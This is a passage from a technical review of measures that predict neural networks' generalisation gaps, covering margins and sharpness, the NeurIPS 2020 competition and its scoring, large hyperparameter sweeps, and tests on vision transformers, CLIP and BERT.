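Some of the nine-layer networks were trained on data with 20% of the labels corrupted. This widens the range of generalization gaps, but practitioners rarely choose between networks trained on clean and corrupted labels. Mouton found that different kinds of noise in the training data can affect a network's overall margin very differently, so results for corrupted labels may not apply even to other kinds of noisy data.

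### One hundred networks with different initial weights

Banburski and colleagues trained 100 five-layer networks to tell cars from birds, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They kept the architecture and other hyperparameters the same but varied the standard deviation of the random initial weights from 0.01 to 0.05. The networks ended up with different test errors, which the researchers compared with the normalised logit margins.

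The researchers sorted the networks into ten groups of ten and averaged within each group. Groups with a larger area under the sorted margin curve had lower test error. Networks with more training examples close to the smallest margin had higher test error on average.

The test used no fitted coefficients, which is an advantage over the 2018 study. But it averaged ten networks at a time, which hides how much individual networks vary, and a user choosing between two networks needs the individual values. The test also cannot separate the effect of the margin from that of the initial weights. Networks with larger initial weights had both smaller normalised margins and higher test error, so simply ranking the networks from smallest to largest initial weights might have predicted their order about as well.

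### The 2020 competition

The competition that Jiang and colleagues ran at NeurIPS 2020 dealt with several of these problems. Contestants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps. The organisers ran the code on networks that contestants had not seen.

The collection has 550 networks trained on six image datasets and divided into eight tasks, numbered 1 to 9 with no Task 3. Each task consists of networks trained on one dataset with different hyperparameters. Task 1, for example, has 96 networks, one for every combination of two widths, two depths, two numbers of dense layers, two dropout rates, two weight decays and three batch sizes. Contestants could download Tasks 1 and 2. Tasks 4 and 5 determined the public leaderboard, and Tasks 6 to 9 stayed hidden and decided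 the winner. Each team could make only one valid submission to the final round, so nobody could tune a measure to the hidden tasks.

The organisers trained all the networks to nearly the same low training loss, which deals with the objection about unequal training errors. Depth varied in every task, and measures could not use coefficients fitted to the hidden networks. However, all the networks were convolutional, with no skip connections and at most 12 convolutional layers.

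### Conditional mutual information

The competition's organisers scored entries by *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much information a generalisation measure gives about the generalisation gap once some of the hyperparameters are known. They did not use Kendall's tau, because a measure can get a high tau just by reflecting a hyperparameter. In their 2019 paper, Jiang and colleagues give the example of a measure that captures depth perfectly and guesses at random between networks of equal depth, which would get a tau of 0.362 on their networks.

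For each pair of networks, the score depends only on which network has the higher value of the measure and which has the larger gap.

1. Choose a set of hyperparameters, such as depth alone, and group the networks that have the same values for them.
2. Within each group, compute the mutual information between the two facts over all pairs, which is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other.
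3. Average over the groups and divide by the average uncertainty about which gap is larger, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat this for other sets of hyperparameters, including the empty set, and keep the lowest result.

The final score is the average over tasks, usually multiplied by 100. If there are no ties, the calculation for one group simplifies. When the measure orders a share a of the pairs correctly, the group's result is

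1 + a·log₂(a) + (1 − a)·log₂(1 − a)

This score is 0 for a measure that gets half the pairs right, 0.28 for 80%, 0.53 for 90% and 1 for all of them. Here are six invented networks that differ in depth and batch size.

| Network | Depth | Batch size | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 32 | 7 | 10 points |
| Q | 2 | 128 | 9 | 12 points |
| R | 2 | 512 | 8 | 14 points |
| S | 6 | 32 | 1 | 4 points |
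| T | 6 | 128 | 3 | 6 points |
| U | 6 | 512 | 2 | 8 points |

The measure orders 13 of the 15 pairs correctly, missing only Q and R, and T and U. Kendall's tau is therefore 11/15, or 0.73, and the score without grouping is 43. With networks grouped by batch size, each group has one shallow and one deep network, and the measure orders every pair correctly, for a score of 100. With networks grouped by depth, it orders two of the three pairs in each group correctly, for a score of 8. The final score is the lowest of these, 8, because the measure's success came mostly from pairs of one shallow and one deep network.

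The score ignores the direction of the relationship. A measure that orders every pair backwards also gets 100, because reversing it would give a perfect ranking. But someone would have to know the direction in advance to use such a measure.

In *explain the baseline behavior*, a thread on the competition's forum, the participant charlesmartin14 (2020) reported running the sharpness baseline on the public tasks. It scored only 0.5 on Task 1, although its Kendall's tau was between 0.49 and 0.82 within six subsets of the Task 1 networks. This suggests that sharpness ranked networks well within a subset but that its values were not comparable between subsets. An organiser replied that sharpness had done well in the 2019 sweep, whose networks resembled those of Task 2, but not on Task 1.

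The same participant found that training accuracy alone scored 7.6 on average, compared with 5.5 for sharpness. The organiser confirmed that training had stopped above 99% accuracy rather than at exactly 100%, so the networks still differed slightly in how well they fit the training data. He added that training accuracy had not been a good predictor on the hidden tasks.

The organisers present the score as a step towards finding causes of generalisation. Another participant, rjohnson0186 (2020), objected in *Confusion About Contest Metric* that a number computed after training cannot cause anything about the network, and that hyperparameters affect both the number and the gap. The organiser answered that he meant causation in a statistical sense, and that a good measure should work whichever hyperparameters are held fixed. rjohnson0186 accepted the use of the worst case but not the statistical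 notion of causation. The dispute matters little for choosing between networks, since a measure only has to predict the gap.

### The winning entry and its margin measures

Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the three measures they entered. The one that won the competition does not use margins. It multiplies two numbers:

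- The Davies–Bouldin index compares how widely the images of each class are scattered at a hidden layer with how far apart the classes are. A low value means tight, well-separated classes.
- Label-wise mixup averages two training images of the same class pixel by pixel and records how often the network misclassifies the blends.

The other two were margin measures that used the normalised hidden-layer margins of the 2018 study but averaged the five statistics instead of fitting a regression. They also computed the margins on altered training images, either blends or images with changed contrast, zoom and orientation. Natekar and Sharma argue that two networks can have the same margins on the original images but different margins on altered ones, and that the network with larger margins on the altered images should handle new data better.

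On Task 2, the mean margin on unaltered images scored 40, compared with 16 for the organisers' sharpness measure and 5 for a measure based on spectral norms and margins. On Task 1 it scored 1.9, and no baseline scored above 2.8. Using blended images raised the Task 2 score to 47 but lowered the Task 1 score to 1.1. This type of measure predicted gaps well with fitted coefficients, but was nearly useless without them on Task 1's small CIFAR-10 networks. The tests with and without fitted coefficients differ in too many other ways to attribute the contrast in results to the coefficients alone.

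The order of the entries changed on the hidden tasks. On Tasks 4 and 5, the margins on blended images averaged 38.9 and the product of the index and mixup averaged 23.9. On Tasks 6 to 9, the margins fell to 13.9 while the product scored 22.9. Someone choosing a measure by its public leaderboard results would have chosen the margins. The product was also unreliable, scoring 0 on Task 1.

### Input margins along the main directions of variation

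Mouton and colleagues tested their constrained margins on the collection, which the organisers had made public after the competition. A constrained margin is the distance to the boundary measured only along the few directions in which the training images vary most. For each task, they computed Kendall's tau between the networks' mean margins and their test accuracies. In the table, "NiN" stands for Network in Network and "VGG-like" for networks resembling VGG, two families of convolutional networks.

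| Task | Networks | Dataset | Constrained input | Plain input | First hidden layer | All hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 2 | NiN | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 4 | Fully convolutional, with batch normalisation | CINIC-10 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 5 | Fully convolutional, without it | CINIC-10 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
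| 6 | NiN | Oxford Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 7 | NiN | Oxford Pets | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 8 | VGG-like | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| 9 | NiN | CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Average | | | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Constrained margins had the highest tau in six of the eight tasks. Their average tau of 0.66 means that they ordered about 83% of pairs correctly, compared with 62% for plain input margins. For hidden margins, the choice of layer again made a large difference. On Task 4, tau fell from 0.80 at the first hidden layer to 0.11 at the last, while on Task 1 it rose from 0.58 to 0.83. Mouton and colleagues note that they chose the best layers to report after seeing the results, which favours the hidden margins.

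They also compared their measure with published scores for the competition. The logit margins here use the clustering-based divisor from Chuang's group.

| Task | Winning entry | Hidden margins on blended images | Logit margins | Constrained input margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 39.4 |
| 2 | 32.1 | 47.3 | 26.8 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 15.9 | 34.6 | 16.9 | 5.1 |
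| 6 | 44.0 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 30.5 |
| 7 | 12.6 | 22.0 | 2.1 | 12.6 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 13.5 |
| 9 | 25.9 | 20.8 | 15.8 | 51.5 |
| Average of 6–9 | 22.9 | 13.9 | 6.5 | 27.0 |

A measure that orders 80% of the pairs correctly in every group would score about 27. The 6.5 for logit margins corresponds to about 65%. Constrained margins lead the winning entry only because of Task 9. On the other three final tasks, the winning entry averages 21.9 against 18.9 for constrained margins. Mouton and colleagues made all their design choices on Tasks 1 to 5 and tuned nothing on the final tasks, but those tasks were already public, so this was not a blind test like the competition.

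### Why plain input margins do badly

Mouton and colleagues had restricted the search because the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction in which real images hardly vary. They tested this explanation by measuring margins in different sets of ten directions, starting with those in which the training images vary most. On Tasks 1 and 4, tau fell as the variation decreased, and on Task 1 it became negative. The average margin also shrank quickly after the first few sets, so the boundary is closest in directions that matter less for distinguishing the classes.

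A second test started with a few directions and gradually added more. Tau fell towards its value for plain input margins, which are measured by searching all directions. This fits the explanation, because each added direction gives the search another way to reach a boundary that ordinary images would never cross. Research on adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that fool a network, also supports it. Training a network to resist such changes increases its input margins but can reduce its accuracy on ordinary images.

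The DeepFool results also fit the idea that the nearest boundary is the wrong thing to measure, since finding it more precisely should not then be expected to help. Using this more exact search instead of the first-order formula lowered the average tau of plain input margins from 0.24 to 0.09, but raised that of constrained margins from 0.58 to 0.66.

Task 5 does not fit this account. Adding directions improved the ranking on that task, and the best result, a tau of only 0.4, required 270 directions. Tasks 4 and 5 use the same dataset and architectures and differ only in batch normalisation, but constrained margins had a tau of 0.67 on Task 4 and 0.23 on Task 5. Mouton and colleagues could not trace the poor results on Tasks 5 and 7 to any single hyperparameter.

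On the other tasks, the relationship between constrained margin and test accuracy varied with network depth. In Task 1, the relationship was clear among networks with two convolutional layers and among networks with six, but the same margin corresponded to a different accuracy in each group. The same happened to a lesser degree in Task 6, and also in Tasks 2, 4 and 9. Constrained margins are therefore more reliable for comparing networks of equal depth.

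Mouton and colleagues also noticed that none of their plots showed a network with a large constrained margin and poor accuracy, or one with a small margin and high accuracy. They suggest that a larger constrained margin may always help, even if it does not determine accuracy. That is a reasonable guess from 550 networks, but the networks within each task are very similar, so it needs testing on other kinds of network. Mouton's thesis reviews ordinary margins on the same collection and concludes that, in many cases, margin size does not correlate strongly with held-out error.

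### Other uses of the collections

Researchers have also used the competition networks to test measures that do not involve margins. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021), Schiff, Quanz and colleagues blend training images by increasing amounts and record how a network's accuracy changes. Their best measure, which summarises the resulting curve, averaged 23.6 on the final tasks, 0.7 points above the winning entry but below constrained margins. It was the best of eleven measures they tried on tasks that were already public, so its true advantage over the winning entry may be smaller or zero.

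Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, tested each network on artificial images from a GAN, an image generator trained to imitate real photographs. Without any tuning, their method scored much higher than all three top teams on the tasks with CIFAR-10 or VGG-like networks, including Tasks 1 and 8, where the winning entry did badly. The networks' generalization gaps were therefore predictable on those tasks, so noise in the test accuracies cannot explain the low scores of ordinary margins there. The method needs a generator that produces realistic labelled images for the dataset, and having a good enough generator is close to having a new test set.

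*Maximize margins for robust splicing detection* (2025) applies the 2018 method outside the original collections, to detectors of spliced photographs, which contain part of another picture. The researchers trained 200 detectors and analysed the 138 that reached at least 75% accuracy on images from the source they had trained on. They computed margin statistics at each layer to check whether these correlate with the accuracy the detectors lose on images from other sources. This loss differs from the gap in the earlier studies because the new images come from a different source. It grew as accuracy on the original source rose.

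## Controlled sweeps over training settings

In a controlled sweep, researchers train a network for every combination of a few training settings, so that they can compare networks that differ in only one setting. The 2020 contest gave each measure a single score per task, which does not show which settings' effects the measure can predict. Two groups tested this by training about 10,000 networks each. Jiang and colleagues (2019, published 2020) found sharpness the most promising predictor of the generalisation gap, while Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) found no measure that was reliable in every setting they tested.

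### Seven hyperparameters, 2,187 networks

Jiang and colleagues chose seven hyperparameters and gave each one three values.

| Hyperparameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 |
| Dropout rate | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Learning rate | three per optimiser (0.01, 0.032 and 0.1 for stochastic gradient descent) |
| Depth | 2, 4 or 8 blocks of three convolutional layers |
| Optimiser | stochastic gradient descent with momentum, Adam, RMSProp |
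| Weight decay | three per optimiser, starting at 0 |
| Width | 192, 384 or 768 channels per layer |

The sweep covered 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations of settings. All the networks resembled Network in Network, a plain convolutional design. The researchers trained them on CIFAR-10 until the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01, then computed about 40 measures for each. Repeatedly computing the loss on the full training set would have taken too long, so they estimated it from 100 random batches, which left the final losses spread around 0.01. They discarded the networks that never reached the target loss, fewer than 5% of the total.

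They also left out data augmentation. Networks trained on augmented images often failed to reach the threshold and tend to have smaller gaps, so any measure that reflects training loss would have separated them from the rest for a trivial reason. The researchers repeated the sweep five times on CIFAR-10 and ran it once on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The results hardly varied across the repeats.

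### The granulated Kendall score

Kendall's tau over all 2,187 networks mixes every kind of comparison, including pairs that differ in all seven hyperparameters at once. The granulated score uses only pairs that differ in one:

1. Pick a hyperparameter, say dropout, and fix the other six. This leaves three networks, with dropout rates of 0, 0.25 and 0.5.
2. Compute tau between the measure and the gap for these three networks. With three pairs and no ties, it can only be 1, 1/3, −1/3 or −1.
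3. Repeat for all 729 settings of the other six hyperparameters and average. This gives the measure's score for dropout.
4. Do the same for the other hyperparameters and average the seven scores.

The granulated score helps identify measures that track only one hyperparameter. A hypothetical measure based only on a network's depth has a fairly high overall tau of 0.362, but Jiang and colleagues put its granulated score at 0.11 because it does no better than chance on six of the seven hyperparameters.

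### Results of the 2019 sweep

| Measure | Overall tau | Granulated score |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse logit margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Noisy oracle | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The noisy oracle, included for comparison, is the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Its granulated score is lower than its overall tau because networks that differ in one hyperparameter usually have similar gaps, so the noise swaps their order more often. Magnitude-aware sharpness ranks pairs of networks that differ in one hyperparameter slightly better than the noisy oracle does, but it ranks the whole collection clearly worse. Its granulated score of 0.516 means that it orders about 76% of those pairs correctly, compared with about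 56% for the inverse logit margin.

The sweep includes a tougher baseline made up of rules that practitioners generally believe, such as that more dropout or a smaller batch narrows the generalization gap. The researchers scored each rule on its own hyperparameter.

| Hyperparameter | Inverse logit margin | Magnitude-aware sharpness | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.758 | 0.824 | 0.909 |
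| Batch size | 0.312 | 0.570 | 0.652 |
| Learning rate | 0.234 | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| Optimiser | 0.223 | 0.297 | −0.055 |
| Width | 0.125 | 0.269 | 0.171 |
| Weight decay | −0.211 | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Dropout | −0.593 | 0.148 | 0.969 |

The average of the last column is about 0.59, higher than the average for magnitude-aware sharpness. On networks like these, someone following the seven rules without computing any measure would have predicted the effect of a single change better than the best of the 40 measures. But the rules come from years of looking at held-out accuracy, so they may not be available for a new kind of model. Sharpness improves on the rules most for the choice of optimiser, where the rule of thumb is useless.

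### Why the margin changes sign

The margin measure here is 1/γ², where γ is the 10th percentile of the logit margins over the training set, with no normalisation. A positive score means that networks with larger margins have smaller gaps, as theory suggests. That holds for depth but fails badly for dropout and mildly for weight decay. (Two tables in the paper's appendix print the row with all the signs reversed, but the text and the SVHN results agree with the signs given here.)

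Jiang and colleagues do not explain the reversal. A likely cause is that all the networks stopped at the same average loss. Suppose there are two classes, and one network gives every training example a margin of 4.6, for a loss of 0.01 each. Another network badly misclassifies one example in 500, with a margin of −5, and gives the rest margins of 10. Its average loss is also about 0.01, but its 10th-percentile margin is 10 instead of 4.6. At a fixed loss, the 10th percentile partly reflects how evenly the loss is spread over the examples. Weight decay and dropout shrink both the margins and the gap. They discourage extreme confidence, so they probably spread the loss more evenly.

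Anyone who tuned the dropout rate by picking the network with the largest logit margin would usually have picked the wrong one. In a sweep without dropout or weight decay, the same measure would have averaged 0.33 over the other five hyperparameters, so how well it appears to predict held-out accuracy depends on which settings the researchers chose to vary.

The sweep tests margins only at the logits, not the normalised distances at hidden layers that predicted the gap well in the 2018 collection. It also includes several norms divided by the logit margin, but the division made little difference. Over the five repeats, path norm had an average granulated score of 0.298 by itself and 0.275 after division.

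### Why the spectral bound ranks networks backwards

The spectral bound has a negative score for each of the seven hyperparameters. Its overall tau is −0.537, so reversing its sign would give it a higher tau than magnitude-aware sharpness, which scores 0.484. The reversed bound could be a usable predictor, but a bound on test error that tends to rank models in the wrong order does little to explain that error.

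Depth is a large part of the problem. The bound multiplies one number per layer, so it tends to grow with depth, while deeper networks in this sweep had smaller gaps. Two related measures use the same weight norms but account for depth differently. The first, the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, has an overall tau of −0.297. The second takes the d-th root of that product, where d is the depth, and multiplies it by d. This leaves the scores on the other six hyperparameters unchanged, but raises the depth score from −0.909 to 0.913 and the overall tau to 0.418, slightly above worst-case sharpness.

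### What the sharpness scores depend on

Jiang and colleagues measured sharpness by searching for the largest weight change at which the network still classified 90% of its training examples correctly. A smaller change means a sharper network. Sharpness is usually defined as the rise in loss for a weight change of fixed size. For their magnitude-aware version, they measured each weight's change relative to the weight's own size.

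Replacing the worst-case change with random noise lowered the magnitude-aware score from 0.516 to 0.315. Magnitude-aware sharpness predicts well on its own, but the full theoretical bound built from it did far worse, with a granulated score of −0.059 and an overall tau of −0.158. The bound's depth score, −0.909, is the same as that of a plain weight count, so the bound seems to reflect little more than the number of weights when depth changes.

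When training stopped at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the granulated score of magnitude-aware sharpness halved to 0.256, and path norm overtook it with 0.345. On SVHN with the original threshold, magnitude-aware sharpness kept its granulated score (0.517), and its overall tau rose to 0.568. But ranking the SVHN networks by depth alone gives an overall tau of 0.624, so the high tau is weak evidence by itself, and the granulated score is better evidence.

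The researchers acknowledge that their study is limited to small convolutional networks, two image datasets and seven hyperparameters. They describe the granulated score as a small step towards finding causes.

### The 2020 sweep and its worst cases

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging. They argued that a theory of generalisation should predict well under every change it claims to cover, and that an average can hide a change where it always fails. To look for such failures, they trained networks on every combination of five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training set sizes and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN), which makes 1,000 settings. They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each setting, again to a loss of 0.01, and discarded 300 of the 10,000.

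They call a pair of settings that differ in one hyperparameter an *environment*. An example is a change from 2 to 3 blocks with the learning rate, width, dataset and training set size fixed. Ten networks on each side give 100 pairs to compare. The *sign-error* of a measure C in an environment is

½ · average of [ 1 − sign(G′ − G) · sign(C′ − C) ]

where G and G′ are the gaps of the two networks, and C and C′ are the values of the measure. Without ties, this is the share of pairs that the measure orders wrongly, so 0 is perfect, 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is always wrong. It is Kendall's tau on another scale. The granulated score of 0.516 corresponds to an average sign-error of about 0.24. The difference between the two studies is that Dziugaite and colleagues also take the maximum over environments, which they call the robust sign-error.

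One study made 1.6 million comparisons with 24 measures. All 24 had a robust sign-error of 1, so each measure predicted the wrong direction every time in at least one environment.

The breakdown by hyperparameter is more informative. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data narrows the generalization gap, but some based on Frobenius norms failed for small, shallow networks because the norms grew with the training set. Norm-based measures did better than the others for learning rate. The effect of depth was hard to predict with any of the measures. One of the better measures was the inverse of the largest random noise, scaled to each weight, that a network tolerates. It predicted the effect of going from 3 to 4 blocks well but failed completely from 4 to 5. Nearly all its failures on depth came from CIFAR-10.

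With SVHN alone, each measure was still always wrong in at least one environment, but many had a low sign-error in 90% of environments, and path norm had no errors on depth. One bound based on random noise failed on depth in just ten SVHN environments, all with very wide networks, low learning rates and only 6,250 training images. Users can therefore identify the settings where they shouldn't trust this bound.

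The sharpness measures among the 24 all use random noise. The list leaves out worst-case sharpness measures, including the magnitude-aware one that had the best granulated score in the 2019 sweep. The finding that no measure is robust therefore does not cover that measure.

### Filtering out noise

A test set of 10,000 images gives only an estimate of a network's gap, so when two networks have nearly equal gaps, their observed order may be an accident. Dziugaite and colleagues filtered out such pairs. From the number of test images m and half the observed difference in gap, ε, they computed

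(1 − 2e^(−2mε²))²

which is a lower limit on the probability that the observed order is the true one. They dropped a pair when this was below 0.5 and gave more weight to pairs with higher values. With 10,000 test images, the cut-off works out at a difference of about 2 percentage points. They then dropped any environment that had too few useful pairs left.

Only 328 of the 4,000 width environments passed the filter, because all the networks had far more weights than they needed and making them wider barely changed the gap. The 2019 sweep had no such filter, and its low scores for width (0.269 for magnitude-aware sharpness and only 0.360 for the noisy oracle) probably have the same cause. When Dziugaite and colleagues switched their filter off, average sign-errors generally rose, but the maximum stayed the same.

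The filter probably removes many real 1-point differences, because the standard error with 10,000 test images is only about 0.3 points at 90% accuracy. The sweep is therefore of little use for choosing between networks that are half a point or a point apart, which is a common choice in practice.

### Why the two sweeps disagree

Scoring explains part of the disagreement, but Dziugaite and colleagues report that even their averages differ from those of 2019. On CIFAR-10, none of their measures predicted the effect of depth much better than chance, whereas several scored above 0.8 in the earlier sweep. They attribute the difference to pooling the two datasets, filtering out noise, and training a different population of networks. Two thirds of the 2019 combinations used dropout, while theirs used no dropout or weight decay and only one optimiser.

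The 2019 networks also varied in depth by larger steps, with 2, 4 or 8 blocks, while the 2020 networks went from 2 to 6 blocks in steps of one. Doubling the depth probably changes the gap more than adding one block does, which would make the direction of the change easier to predict.

Path norm and the measures based on tolerance of random noise did well on average in both sweeps, and the spectral measures did badly in both. These findings are the most likely to carry over to other networks of this type. Both groups took their test images from the same source as the training images, so neither sweep tested the measures on data from a different source.

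### Average or worst case

The worst case exposes failures that an average can hide, and it leads researchers to the settings where a theory breaks down. For example, a measure that ordered every pair correctly for six hyperparameters and every pair wrongly for dropout would have a granulated score of (6 − 1)/7, or 0.71. That is better than any real measure in the 2019 sweep, but someone using it to tune dropout would be wrong every time. The logit margin is a real but milder example.

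But because the robust sign-error is a maximum over hundreds of environments, a measure that fails in one environment out of 1,000 gets the same score of 1 as a measure that fails in all of them. When all 24 measures tie at this worst possible value, the test has not separated good ones from bad ones. The result also depends on how finely one divides the environments. In an appendix, Dziugaite and colleagues pooled all pairs that share the same change, such as every change from 2 to 3 blocks, whatever the other settings. The maximum for some measures, including path norm divided by the margin, then fell well below 1.

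They also ran a test that does not involve ranking, in which they fitted a single straight line for each measure to predict the size of the gap, chosen to minimize the largest error over all settings. Many measures beat a baseline that always predicts the same number, so they carry some information that transfers across settings. The measures had similar average errors but differed more in their largest errors. This favours looking at the worst case, at least when the score captures size and not just direction.

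The right criterion depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to explain generalisation should care about every failure, because one clear counterexample can refute a general theory. Someone choosing among trained models needs a measure that is usually right for the changes they actually make, so an average over those changes suits them better. The most useful results for them in both papers are the breakdown by hyperparameter and figures such as the 90th percentile of a measure's sign-error across environments.

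### Rényi sharpness within one architecture

Later sweeps have mostly tested new versions of sharpness. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed Rényi sharpness in 2025, compared it with older measures on six combinations of network and dataset, drawn from residual networks of 18 or 34 layers, a small vision transformer, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For each combination on the CIFAR datasets, they varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and optimiser, and evaluated the measures with Kendall's tau. They never compared networks of different depth or width, which removes the easiest way to get a misleadingly high tau.

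In their charts, Rényi sharpness correlates more strongly with the gap than the trace of the Hessian, the norm of the weights, a noise-based measure from the 2019 sweep, and worst-case sharpness with or without the magnitude correction. They tuned both the order α of the Rényi measure and the radius of the worst-case measures on held-out data, trying 13 values for each, which makes the comparison fairer than if they had tuned only α. But all the reported correlations are best cases, and a user without held-out data could not choose α or the radius this way.

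Zhang and colleagues trained with data augmentation for a fixed 200 epochs because that is how people usually train. Jiang and colleagues had avoided both, having found that with a fixed number of epochs the training loss alone could predict the generalization gap. Zhang and colleagues tried to even out the speed of training by scaling the learning rate with the batch size, but they did not compare their measures against training loss. They also measured the gap in loss rather than accuracy. Their results are therefore promising for ranking networks of one architecture by loss, but are weaker evidence about held-out accuracy.

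### Directional sharpness

Tan and colleagues wanted a measure that an outside auditor could use to check a model's quality, including a model whose training went wrong. Their *directional sharpness* does not describe one point in the space of weights. It describes what happens when one continues training from that point for a few steps:

1. Draw a small random batch of training examples and compute its loss and its sharpness. Sharpness here is the length of the gradient times a fixed radius.
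2. Take one step of sharpness-aware minimisation, the training method that seeks flat solutions, on that batch.
3. Repeat for a set number of steps.
4. Divide each squared sharpness by the loss on its batch, take logarithms and report their standard deviation.

If the ratio stays at 1 for three steps, directional sharpness is 0. If the ratio goes from 0.1 to 1 to 10, directional sharpness is about 1.9. The idea is that a model in a wide, flat region will stay there, while one in a small flat region will soon move into a steeper one.

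Measuring sharpness on small batches also reveals conflicts between examples' gradients, which the full training set can hide. Suppose two training examples have gradients of 5 and −5. Their average is 0, so a sharpness computed from the gradient on both together is 0, although each example alone has a steep slope. Tan and colleagues argue that overfitting and backdoors tend to produce such conflicts.

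They prove that if the model is near a minimum from which sharpness-aware minimisation does not escape, the expected squared sharpness stays below a constant times the starting loss, and that exponential growth implies an unstable minimum. This supports the raw sharpness values better than the final score. One of their lemmas shows that the expected squared sharpness always stays within constant multiples of the loss, so dividing by the loss, as the default score does, would cancel most of the growth that the theorem treats as a sign of instability. They divide by the loss because the resulting score correlated slightly better with generalisation in practice.

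The paper reports that its score correlates significantly more strongly with the gap than the best static measures do. It also reports that the score flags overfitted and backdoored models that both test accuracy and ordinary sharpness miss, and that computing it is four times faster than measuring test accuracy. Wizwand, a website that catalogues benchmark results, lists a Spearman correlation of 0.902 for Tan and colleagues on a grid of 1,152 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Spearman's correlation compares rank orders, as Kendall's tau does, but usually gives higher numbers. For normally distributed data, 0.902 corresponds to a tau of roughly 0.73. That would be well above the 0.484 of magnitude-aware sharpness, the highest overall tau of any real measure in the 2019 table, but the two collections of networks differ. The objection that led to the granulated score also applies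 to any single correlation over a whole grid. Mixing two datasets makes part of the ranking especially easy, because CIFAR-100 networks generally have much larger gaps.

### An experiment with an exact formula for the gap

All these studies estimate the gap from test images and have no independent way to tell why a measure succeeds. Gonon (2026), in *proxies for generalization*, avoids the problem with a toy task. The input is a single number drawn evenly from −1 to 1, and its label is its sign. With probability p, a random sign replaces the label. A network with one hidden layer of 8,096 ReLU units learns the task until it makes almost no training errors. Its true error rate is then

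p/2 + (1 − p) · W/2

where W is the total length of the stretches where the network predicts the wrong sign. With p = 0.2 and W = 0.1, the error is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. No classifier can avoid the 0.1, and the 0.04 comes from the network's own mistakes. When training error is zero, this error rate is also the gap.

Gonon varied p and computed the correlation of each measure with the gap, averaging over five runs.

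| Measure | Mean correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Number of times the prediction changes sign | 0.92 |
| W, the length of the wrongly predicted stretches | 0.88 |
| Share of inputs with a logit margin of at most 1 in size | 0.72 |
| Worst-case sharpness (one gradient step) | 0.62 |
| Top eigenvalue of the Hessian | 0.62 |
| Rise in loss under noise scaled to each weight | 0.51 |
| Steepest slope of the logit difference | 0.49 |

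W does not reach 1 because the unavoidable error also changes with p. The margin measure is the best of the general-purpose ones, but its correlation falls to 0.63 when the cut-off shrinks from 1 to 0.1. Gonon argues that margins and sharpness describe how sensitive a network is, not whether it is right. A network can be wrong with large margins over a long stretch, and the margin measure would not detect this.

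The formula makes this argument precise, but the correlations are weaker evidence. Only the share of corrupted labels varies, so almost anything that increases with label noise would correlate with the gap. More corruption forces the network to change its prediction more often, which makes its loss more sensitive to the weights and also widens the gap. Jiang and colleagues had warned against this design in 2019 because training on different shares of random labels changes the dataset artificially. The margin measure also covers all possible inputs. Computing it is easy in one dimension with a known distribution but impossible for photographs, where a researcher has only the margins of the training examples.

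## Comparisons across architectures, pretrained models and training objectives

The controlled sweeps compared small convolutional networks trained from random weights with cross-entropy loss. People today often choose among transformers, networks pretrained on a much larger dataset, or models trained with different loss functions. Until 2023 there was little systematic evidence on whether sharpness could rank such models, and there is still little for margins.

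### Vision transformers, CLIP and BERT

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested two hypotheses about magnitude-aware sharpness. The strong hypothesis is that it correlates highly with test error. The weak hypothesis is that the flattest models do well, even if some sharp models do just as well. They took four groups of models from earlier work:

- 56 vision transformers that learned ImageNet from scratch, with different amounts of data augmentation and weight decay, and with or without dropout and stochastic depth (which skips random layers during training).
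- Vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, and then fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet.
- 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. One is the original, and the other 71 are copies fine-tuned on ImageNet with random choices of learning rate, training length, weight decay, label smoothing and augmentation.
- 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must say whether one sentence follows from the other. The copies differ only in their random seed.

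They also trained 200 18-layer residual networks (ResNet-18) and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept those with at most 1% training error. The table gives Kendall's tau between sharpness and test error within each group. A positive value means sharper models tended to have higher test error, as the theory of flat minima predicts. "Normalised" means they first divided each example's logits by their standard deviation. Each entry uses the second-smallest perturbation size they tried.

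| Models | Worst case | Worst case, normalised | Random noise | Random noise, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, ImageNet from scratch | −0.42 | 0.08 | −0.44 | 0.44 |
| Vision transformers, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | −0.10 | −0.48 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.21 |
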